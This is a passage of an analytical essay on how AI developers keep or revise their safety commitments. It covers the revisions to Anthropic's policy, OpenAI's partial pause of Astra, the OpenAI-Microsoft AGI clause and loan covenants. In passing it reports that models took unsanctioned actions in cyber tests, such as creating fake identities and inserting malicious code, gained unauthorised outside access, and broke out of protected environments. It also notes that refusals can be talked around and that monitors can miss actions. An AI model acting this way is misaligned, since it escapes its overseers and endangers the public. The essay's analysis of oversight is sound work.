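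Fewer interruptions may mean that Anthropic had become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, but they may also mean that it was accepting more risk to please customers. The percentages alone don't settle this, because they don't show how many dangerous requests the new safeguards let through. Everyone can see when a company ends a halt, but it can easily loosen a restricted release as in Schelling's salami tactics, widening access or relaxing a filter many times without any single change attracting much attention.

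Restricting access also does not stop a model from acting without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most of these actions came from Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's Mythos series. The testers were the sort of trusted users a company would give access to.

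### Internal-only use

A company can also use a model internally and choose not to release it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2, and said its staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains as part of ordinary research.

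Danger is only one of the plausible reasons that Mowshowitz gives in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) for Anthropic keeping Model 2 back. The model could also be specialised for internal work, or Anthropic could be worried that a release would help its rivals advance. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, which makes it valuable to an AI company even without customers.

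Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, as long as nobody steals the weights. It is a poor substitute for halting development, because the company keeps running the model and may use it to build a stronger one. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, and one of the models involved had never been released. Anthropic found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. OpenAI's framework addresses this danger by requiring safeguards for Critical models during development, regardless of any plan to release them.

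In practice, OpenAI restricted the internal use of Astra. It required a model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and gave access to a limited group before making it more widely available as a coding assistant. These precautions are useful, but they set conditions for using a model and do not amount to stopping.

Internal-only use also leaves fewer people to check the model. When a company releases a model, customers and independent researchers find faults that its own testers missed. If the company keeps the model to itself, outsiders may not know what it can do or even that it exists. That would make it harder for them to tell whether the company was meeting its commitments when those commitments mattered most. For internal use to be an acceptable alternative to a pause, the company would at least have to give outside inspectors access to the model and records of its actions.

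### When part of the response is enough

Halting development prevents the model from escaping or attacking anyone during further training and testing, keeps it away from criminals, and gives the developer time before an even more capable model arrives. A partial response may do one of these things well and another badly.

OpenAI's decision to pause only some of its work makes most sense as a way to prevent another break-in. Suppose a developer runs ten workloads, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious escape every month. It moves three of them to secure environments where the chance is 1 in 2,000, and pauses the other seven. The expected number of escapes falls from 0.1 a month to 0.0015, a reduction of 98.5 percent. A complete halt would reduce it to zero, but would also stop three fairly safe workloads, which might include research on making the model safer. OpenAI moved its safety and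 alignment work to the new environments first, which is a good reason not to stop everything.

But the benefit depends on how secure the new environments are. If they share a flaw and the chance of escape is 1 in 200, the reduction is only 85 percent. The estimate for Astra would be especially uncertain because the model is good at breaking out of protected environments. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets modelled on the company's internal systems, although OpenAI does not rely on those components alone for its security. A complete halt remains safe even if the developer has overestimated its defences.

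A restricted release can prevent almost as much misuse as a full halt if the dangerous function can be separated from the rest of the model. Most people who want help with spreadsheets or essays don't need working attacks on a browser. But the restriction has to withstand determined attempts to get around it. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone determined enough can still talk Astra out of its refusals, and that the real defence is the monitoring that may catch them afterwards. OpenAI warns that its monitor for unauthorised actions by the model can miss some of them, or intervene only after the harm is done.

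A partial pause is least convincing as a way to gain time. OpenAI's largest training run was the work most likely to produce a more dangerous successor, so pausing it slowed progress more than pausing dozens of small experiments would have. But that benefit largely ended on 28 August. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's later disclosure that it had been training a new internal model since that date, and that the model already outperformed all its predecessors on the company's benchmarks. If OpenAI can move so far ahead of Astra in about a week, he argues, "these pauses in training are not going to end up meaning very much".

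He is right if the purpose was to delay stronger models. He is less persuasive about security, because a safer training environment keeps working after training resumes, and the new model presumably benefited from it. He could have made the same criticism of a complete halt that ended on the same day. To gain more time, OpenAI would have needed to keep its largest runs on hold until it had good evidence that the next model would be safe to train, and the clause on Critical capability did not require that.

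Partial responses are also harder for outsiders to check. If OpenAI had promised to stop all work on Astra, a single active training run would have proved a breach. With a selective pause, an inspector has to know the security standard and check each workload against it. Anyone scoring a forecast that OpenAI would "halt" development would face the same difficulty. A developer that wants credit for a partial response should list what it has stopped and what it has continued, and let someone outside the company verify the list. OpenAI reported the main categories in August, but its statement that "a significant number" of workloads remained paused gave the public no way to tell how much of Astra's development had stopped.

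## Rewriting one's own commitment

When a developer carries out only part of a promised response, anyone can compare what it did with the published promise. The developer can avoid that comparison by rewriting the promise. AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can amend them without an outsider's consent, whereas the EU's finance ministers in 2003 needed a proposal from the Commission to change their own recommendations. Deleting a trigger ensures that no model can set it off, so an amendment can be an unlisted option even if no model has reached the threshold. Many amendments are harmless or useful, because the first drafters had to guess how to test models that did not exist yet.

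### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that it was the first framework of its kind and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy matched safeguards to levels of model capability, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original as "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures kept the risks acceptable.

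The 2023 version already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. The second version, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The new condition was more likely to be met, because a rival nearing a threshold with weaker safeguards is a fairly ordinary event in a competitive industry.

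Anthropic has amended the policy eight times.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels, promise to pause, narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider escape clause; six months between evaluations instead of three |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for automated AI research; new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
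| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Promise to pause dropped; roadmap and risk reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More outside oversight of risk reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
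| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same main parts as 3.0; still current in December 2026 |

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 divides the old policy's demands into things Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do and things it thinks the whole industry should do. The unilateral commitments are modest. Anthropic promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model could sabotage the training or use of its successors, the company will describe the model's abilities and how it monitors them.

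The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. They include protecting a model's weights from theft by state-level attackers, which the old policy required of Anthropic alone at its next security level. They also include providing, at certain thresholds, a "strong argument" that a developer's models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not promise to follow them by itself.

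Both the old and the new policy tie Anthropic's strictest safeguards to its rivals' conduct. The old policy required those safeguards and let Anthropic relax them if a rival was less careful. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably much of the time. Anthropic would then have kept the strict safeguards under the old policy, but it doesn't have to adopt them under the new one.

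To compensate, Anthropic added disclosure requirements, including a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any internal ones that it thinks add significant risk. It assesses both the overall danger and Anthropic's own contribution to it, and explains why the company decided to proceed. Anthropic could therefore report that the industry's risks are unacceptable and still proceed. If its decision rests partly on how little risk it adds, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. At first, independent review was compulsory only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had redacted the report significantly. Version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewer.

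The other addition is a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, but that they are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one that the company achieved. In February, Anthropic set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match everyone in its public bug-hunting programme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027, expressed moderate confidence, and finished on 6 October. Outsiders can follow such a goal more easily than the old policy's ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic never clearly defined, but the company still judges for itself whether it has met the goal.

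Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for automated AI research. The next threshold in the old policy was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The new one is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had used that measure for the higher of its two research thresholds, so version 3.0 in effect deleted the lower one. It also deleted the duty that came with the lower threshold, to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how the company had reduced them.

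Some readers took the new wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and said this didn't change much of substance. But models will probably double researchers' productivity before they double the rate of progress, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to share the same computers.

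Version 3.0 also removed the references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed only as a capability under assessment. Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills. The policy apparently had no cyber threshold, so the restriction was voluntary.

### The charge of a broken promise

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, says its biggest change is the move away from implied promises to pause. Critics call this a broken promise. Their charge has three premises: that Anthropic made a commitment, that others relied on it, and that the power to amend the policy did not include the power to remove its core.

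Anthropic used the word "commitment", which supports the claim that it made one. Its staff apparently went further in private. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post reported hearing from Anthropic employees, more than a dozen times, that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

The usual reply is that the escape clause made the commitment conditional all along. Karnofsky adds that he had always presented if-then commitments as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company is responsible for that impression. The critic accepts that Karnofsky had been clear, but says that other employees never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did.

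The escape clause is also a weaker defence than it seems, because Anthropic didn't use it. To use it, the company would have had to conclude that a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then press the government to act. Using the clause would also have kept the promise in place in case rivals later improved.

Another objection is that the policy never bound Anthropic at all. If its leaders could rewrite the policy whenever they thought a pause unwise, then a pause really depended on their own opinion. On this view, Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document that it published for transparency and might change at any time. One defender answered that Anthropic had stated clearly in the policy when it would pause, and that its freedom to change those conditions was a separate matter. This describes the text fairly but doesn't help Anthropic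 much, because the company either withdrew a firm commitment or let people believe that a revisable plan was firmer than it was.

There is less evidence that others relied on the promise. Another commenter wrote that many people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had planned around it. The critic who recalled the talk of masts estimated that about 60 percent of talent and funding in AI safety had gone into testing models and developing commitments based on the tests. A commenter from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disputed the suggestion that METR had drawn many experienced people away from other safety work. The estimate also covers a strategy that many organisations shared, so it is weak evidence of how many people were counting on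 Anthropic to pause.

Other companies and governments built on the policy. Williams and Freund note that frameworks like Anthropic's were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws remain in force without Anthropic's promise to pause, so lawmakers relied on the policy's format more than on that promise. A promise can be broken even if nobody relied on it, but reliance affects how much harm the breach does and how much the company owes the people it disappointed.

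The dispute over the power to amend is about what readers could reasonably expect. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy. The critics expected it to adjust safeguards as it learned more, but not to abandon the link between dangerous capabilities and a pause, which many of them saw as the policy's whole point. Karnofsky replies that other major projects he has worked on changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed that only the details of this one would change. He thinks people should expect a completely new way of managing risk to change dramatically.

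His expectation was reasonable for someone inside the project, but outsiders had only the published text and what employees told them. A commitment can mean something even if its author may amend it, because amending it in public has a downside for the author. But an unlimited power to amend is hard to reconcile with the image of the mast, because Odysseus had told his crew to ignore any new orders. Anthropic did nothing that the wording of the policy forbade, but it withdrew what the people it addressed could reasonably have understood as a promise to pause, and it did so when that promise was becoming burdensome. What the audience could reasonably have understood is also the standard that makes sense of Obama's red line.

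### Pausing, using the escape clause, or dropping the promise

Williams and Freund compare three options for a company that can't build the required safeguards in time. It could keep its promise and pause. In Anthropic's view, it would then fall behind less careful developers and lose its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise but invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why, and add other measures.

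They prefer the open course because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company won't follow. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, and they still expect it to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. This troubles them less than it troubles others, partly because they already thought a pause was unlikely. They worry more that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding reports or roadmaps.

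The case against the escape clause is less convincing than it first appears, because version 3.0 also lets Anthropic justify a release by arguing that the release adds little to the overall risk. The temptation to understate that contribution remains. Version 3.0 does have the advantage of requiring Anthropic to publish the argument regularly and get the board and the Trust to approve it, but Anthropic could have accepted the same duties while keeping the promise and the escape clause.

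Williams and Freund themselves think that Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. It has since done more. In its October roadmap, the company promised a policy framework on how fast AI development should go, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November its chief executive set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

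Anthropic later showed that it was sometimes willing to delay a release. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its promise, Johnson (2026) reported that it would delay its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking by the model (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

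The delay weakens the claim that dropping the promise meant Anthropic would never stop for safety. The rise in the share price also suggests that a short delay need not ruin a company, although investors may have been reacting to something else. But six weeks without a release costs far less than the pause of several years that Karnofsky feared, and Anthropic can end the delay at any time. Outsiders can now ask only whether Amodei is satisfied, whereas the old policy would have let them ask whether the safeguards met the required standard.

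### OpenAI's clause about rivals and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has an escape clause that lets it lower its safety requirements if a rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The conditions are stricter than Anthropic's. Besides announcing the change and remaining more protective than the rival, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and share information to prove that its safeguards are still better.

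OpenAI may need to do very little to stay more protective than its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests and the rival's block 40 percent. OpenAI could drop to 41 percent and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Once criminals can get help from the rival's model, a second model with weak safeguards seems to add less risk. A third company could then reason the same way.

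The clause covers the level of safeguards and does not mention the promise to halt development of a model with Critical capability. OpenAI might still be able to use the clause to shorten a halt, because a lower Critical standard would be easier to specify.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It chose to rewrite the whole framework after announcing on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability, the top threshold, in Astra. In that notice, OpenAI described the framework as "a guide" for identifying progress and planning what the company would do, which is softer language than a promise to halt. Eleven days later, it said it would "evolve" the framework to fit future models and the environments in which they operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was already under way.

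OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its April 2025 framework by early December 2026. It still linked to that framework on 1 September, when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company protects models from training to release. The November system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), still uses the High and Critical thresholds and places both new models at Critical for cybersecurity.

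The promise to halt therefore still stands in the latest published text, but OpenAI did not mention it on 18 August, when it described its partial pause, or on 1 September, when it declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It has since developed more models at the Critical level. This may be consistent with the promise, since a halt ends once the company has specified an adequate standard. But OpenAI has not said publicly that this is why it was free to continue, and because it no longer discusses the promise, outsiders have little to rely on.

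### Before the trigger, while it is pending, and after it has fired

An amendment made long before a trigger fires deserves the least suspicion, because the company doesn't yet know which of its models the rule will affect and critics have time to object. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, when it said that none of its models had Critical capability. Fortune (2025) reported that one critic wrote on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was glad overall that the company had updated the framework, because nobody strictly required it to.

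Drafters can also become careless when the trigger seems distant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, said that the Critical threshold for hacking "sounds extremely high". A model reached it less than seventeen months after OpenAI published that version. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before then. If it had, it could have clarified the halt clause before it had a large training run to protect.

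A trigger is pending when there is evidence that it may have fired but nobody has made a finding. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research while the trigger was pending. On 10 February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold because it could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold, so later models would not be tested against it.

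The rewrite has innocent explanations. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for a year, so it was not a sudden response to one model. The old threshold was also a poor one because it depended on subjective judgment. And Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for new models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. These reports partly overlapped with the affirmative case. But Anthropic could have replaced the vague threshold with a clearer one at about the same level. Instead, it chose a much higher one and dropped the requirement to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

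Version 2.2 is a smaller example. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The old footnote had excluded only insiders working for a state. Staff had disagreed about what the standard required, and the amendment adopted the less demanding interpretation. Karnofsky may be right that the stricter reading was unrealistic, but Anthropic would have been more persuasive if it had said so a year earlier.

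An amendment made after a trigger has fired can properly change future duties, but it can't undo an earlier failure. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. It also admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish the safety margin the policy required, and that it had relied on rough predictions. The new policy took this difficulty into account. These lapses were minor and Anthropic reported them openly. Still, both times it changed the rule to fit what it had done, and a three-day overrun is weak evidence that the interval needed to double.

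Amendments to a pending trigger probably need the closest scrutiny, because the company knows more than the public about how the tests are going and can present the change as routine maintenance. Once it has announced that a model crossed a line, everyone can see that it is changing the rules afterwards. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before changes to economic rules take effect. The same delay would have kept Anthropic's old threshold in force until February 2028, which is too long when tests can become outdated within months. Applying the old threshold to just one more model would have shown whether the new text let Anthropic avoid an awkward finding.

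OpenAI's rewrite will fall at more than one of these stages, depending on the field. In cybersecurity, the Critical trigger has already fired. In biology, OpenAI rates its latest models High, and Mowshowitz doubts that they are Critical but isn't sure. In AI self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released at High. Critical would require a superhuman AI researcher, or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If the new version drops the halt clause, OpenAI will no longer have a duty to stop in AI self-improvement, where stopping might matter most. The new version will not change whether OpenAI should have halted work on Astra in August 2026, because the April 2025 text governed that decision.

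## Renegotiating the contract or restructuring the party that owes

An AI developer can amend its own safety policy without asking anyone, but it needs the other party's consent to amend a contract. When an if-then commitment is part of a contract, the other party has a right to the promised response and can insist on it, waive it, or agree to new terms in return for something else. An actor that gets a waiver or new terms has not broken its promise, even though the original response never happens.

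Both parties can gain from a waiver, as in efficient breach. If a response would cost the actor 100 and is worth 60 to the other party, any payment between 60 and 100 for a waiver leaves both better off. If the response is also worth 70 to people outside the contract, its total value is 130, more than its cost of 100. The two parties would still waive it, because neither needs the outsiders' consent.

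### Microsoft's rights and artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft had such a commitment for almost seven years. If OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would have no rights to it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The idea goes back to Microsoft's first investment, of $1 billion. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company had no obligation to license any particular technology and would refuse if a licence conflicted with its mission. OpenAI later described the limit more precisely on its website, as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. Its nonprofit's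 board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the aim was to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

OpenAI decided whether the trigger condition had been met and also stood to gain from the response. In Egypt and Libya, American officials had reason to avoid a finding, but OpenAI had reason to make one too early. Microsoft reportedly worried that it would, and Fortune (2025) notes that observers saw the power to declare AGI as possible leverage over the partnership.

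Microsoft gained some protection from an unpublished 2023 agreement with OpenAI. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI under the agreement only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

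A profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, although someone would still have had to judge what the systems could earn. But the test fits badly with the clause's reported aim of keeping AGI out of commercial use, because the clause would not take effect until the technology could pay investors in full. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029, as The Decoder pointed out, so a model could have met the charter's definition years before it met the contract's. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. If that was true, the clause was already much weaker than OpenAI implied on its website.

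### Trading the trigger away

In 2025 Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to a report carried by The Sun (Malaysia). OpenAI was in a weak position because it needed Microsoft's approval to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit.

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Verification would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, and would also end its access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise run through 2030. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held about 27 percent of the new company afterward, worth roughly $135 billion.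 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

The panel dealt with Microsoft's worry that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, but it did nothing about a late declaration because it had no role until OpenAI made one. The companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*.

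In February 2026, as Amazon and others put new money into OpenAI, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their partnership was intact. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same (OpenAI, 2026).

Two months later they changed the deal again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and Brockman later confirmed that no contractual trigger remained.

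| Terms | Who would decide | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to the AGI system |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and access to research methods |
| From April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud reportedly prompted the April talks, because Microsoft thought the plan might violate their contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer has to hand over 20 percent of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models, and the payments it receives can't end early because of AGI.

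On 3 September, 129 days after the new terms, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, the company's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He personally thought "we're there" but left others to decide (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026).

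The evidence that OpenAI removed the trigger because AGI was close is weak, although the timing looks suspicious. Verification would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so if OpenAI expected a favourable ruling within months, it had a reason to keep the clause. OpenAI may have doubted that a panel would agree, or valued the Amazon business more. Tech Trenches, a newsletter scathing about the launch, also does not treat the sequence of dates as proof of motive.

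Removing the trigger did change the significance of Brockman's remark. Under the October terms, a similar remark would have raised the question of a formal declaration, which a panel would have had to test. By September he could say it freely. Karnofsky expected that removing heavy consequences would make companies more honest about their models, and Brockman may well have been sincere, but nobody had to check whether he was right. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's launch materials left out Astra's score on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is closer to the charter's definition than the mathematics and hacking tests it did publish.

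### Who else had an interest in the clause

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If the clause was meant to stop one large company from controlling AGI, then it was supposed to benefit the public, who had no part in the negotiations.

Its nearest representative was OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company and appoints its directors. But the Foundation also had a financial stake in the company. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts that stake at 26 percent after the restructuring, worth about $130 billion. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. They could reasonably believe that more sales would help the mission, but they were not well placed to notice if the two conflicted. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, had discussed the restructuring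 with OpenAI for nearly a year. When OpenAI announced the April terms, it did not mention discussing them with the attorneys general.

Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, argued in a lawsuit excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy that the directors who joined after the 2023 boardroom crisis were ill equipped to decide independently when a system fell outside Microsoft's licence. A judge sent his case to trial but threw out his claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at his expense. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she said the claim required at least a "quasi-contractual relationship" between him and Microsoft. That claim covered much more than the AGI clause, but it shows how hard it is for an outsider such as Musk to get a remedy from a party to someone else's contract.

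American contract law generally gives no rights to people who merely happen to benefit from a contract. Someone the parties intended to benefit may be able to enforce it, but the parties can usually change the terms until that person has accepted the promise, relied on it or sued, all of which would be hard for a beneficiary such as "humanity".

The public probably lost less than the clause's reputation suggests, because the clause limited what Microsoft could do with AGI but didn't stop OpenAI from selling it. The main loss was the expert panel. A formal finding by outsiders that a company had built AGI would have been useful to governments, although how useful would have depended on criteria that the companies never published.

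### How often borrowers breach their covenants

The AGI clause appeared in a single contract, and nobody ever made a finding under it. In corporate loans, triggers have fired thousands of times. Lenders often include financial covenants, which require the borrower to keep some measure of its finances above or below a threshold. For example, a borrower might have to hold short-term assets worth at least 1.5 times its short-term debts. If the ratio falls to 1.4, the borrower is in default even if it has never missed a payment, and the lender may demand the whole loan back at once but doesn't have to.

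Borrowers often breach loan covenants. In *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, Dichev and Skinner (2002) combined a large database of private loans with borrowers' quarterly accounts. They found breaches of covenants on net worth or the ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts in about 30 percent of loans. Many of the borrowers in breach were not in financial distress. Lenders had set the thresholds tightly so that they could step in early.

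Dichev and Skinner also found unusually few quarters in which borrowers narrowly missed the threshold and unusually many in which they narrowly met it, probably because managers adjusted their accounts or their business to meet it. If so, some managers took an unlisted option to avoid the trigger, even though the trigger was a number in their accounts. An AI developer has more room to do this because it designs many of the tests used to decide whether its model has reached a threshold.

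Inferring breaches from accounts can produce errors, since a loan contract may define a ratio in its own way. Later researchers searched for breaches that companies had reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Control Rights and Capital Structure*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) found that more than a quarter of public companies reported at least one breach between 1996 and 2005. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) found that between 10 and 20 percent of all American nonfinancial public companies reported being in breach in any given year from 1996 to 2008.

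The share of public companies that report a breach in a given year fell by nearly 70 percent between 1997 and 2016, according to Griffin, Nini and Smith in *Losing Control?* They attribute much of the decline to lenders becoming more willing to give up early warnings in exchange for fewer false alarms. Stricter loan terms reveal trouble sooner but also force the parties to deal with many breaches that don't matter.

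### What lenders get for a waiver

When a borrower breaches a loan agreement, the lender rarely demands immediate repayment, because that could bankrupt a borrower that would otherwise have paid, and the lender might then lose money too. Lenders usually waive the breach or amend the agreement, and use the threat of demanding repayment to get better terms.

Roberts and Sufi found that lenders raised interest rates and cut the credit available after a breach. The companies' net borrowing fell sharply and stayed low, and this effect was strongest among those for which other finance was expensive. Few companies switched lenders, despite the worse terms.

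Lenders also influence how the borrower runs its business. In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) used a regression discontinuity design to compare companies just below a covenant threshold with companies just above it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to the breach. Investment fell by about 1 percent of capital per quarter after a breach, or roughly 13 percent of its previous level. The comparison is less reliable than random assignment would be, because Dichev and Skinner's results suggest that some companies just above the threshold had worked to get there.

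Nini, Smith and Sufi found that companies also made fewer acquisitions after a breach, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and were more likely to replace their chief executive. The companies' amended loan agreements contained tighter restrictions. Profits and share prices then improved, and the researchers concluded that lenders' actions made the average company in breach more valuable. That conclusion is harder to establish than the fall in investment, since companies tend to breach covenants after performing poorly and some would have recovered anyway.

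Lenders can also influence the makeup of a borrower's board. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24 percent after a company breached a loan covenant. Most of the new directors had links to lenders.

When lenders in this market waive a covenant violation, they usually give up the response written in the contract in exchange for several others that nobody had specified. Someone who looked only at whether they called the loan would wrongly conclude that covenants hardly matter.

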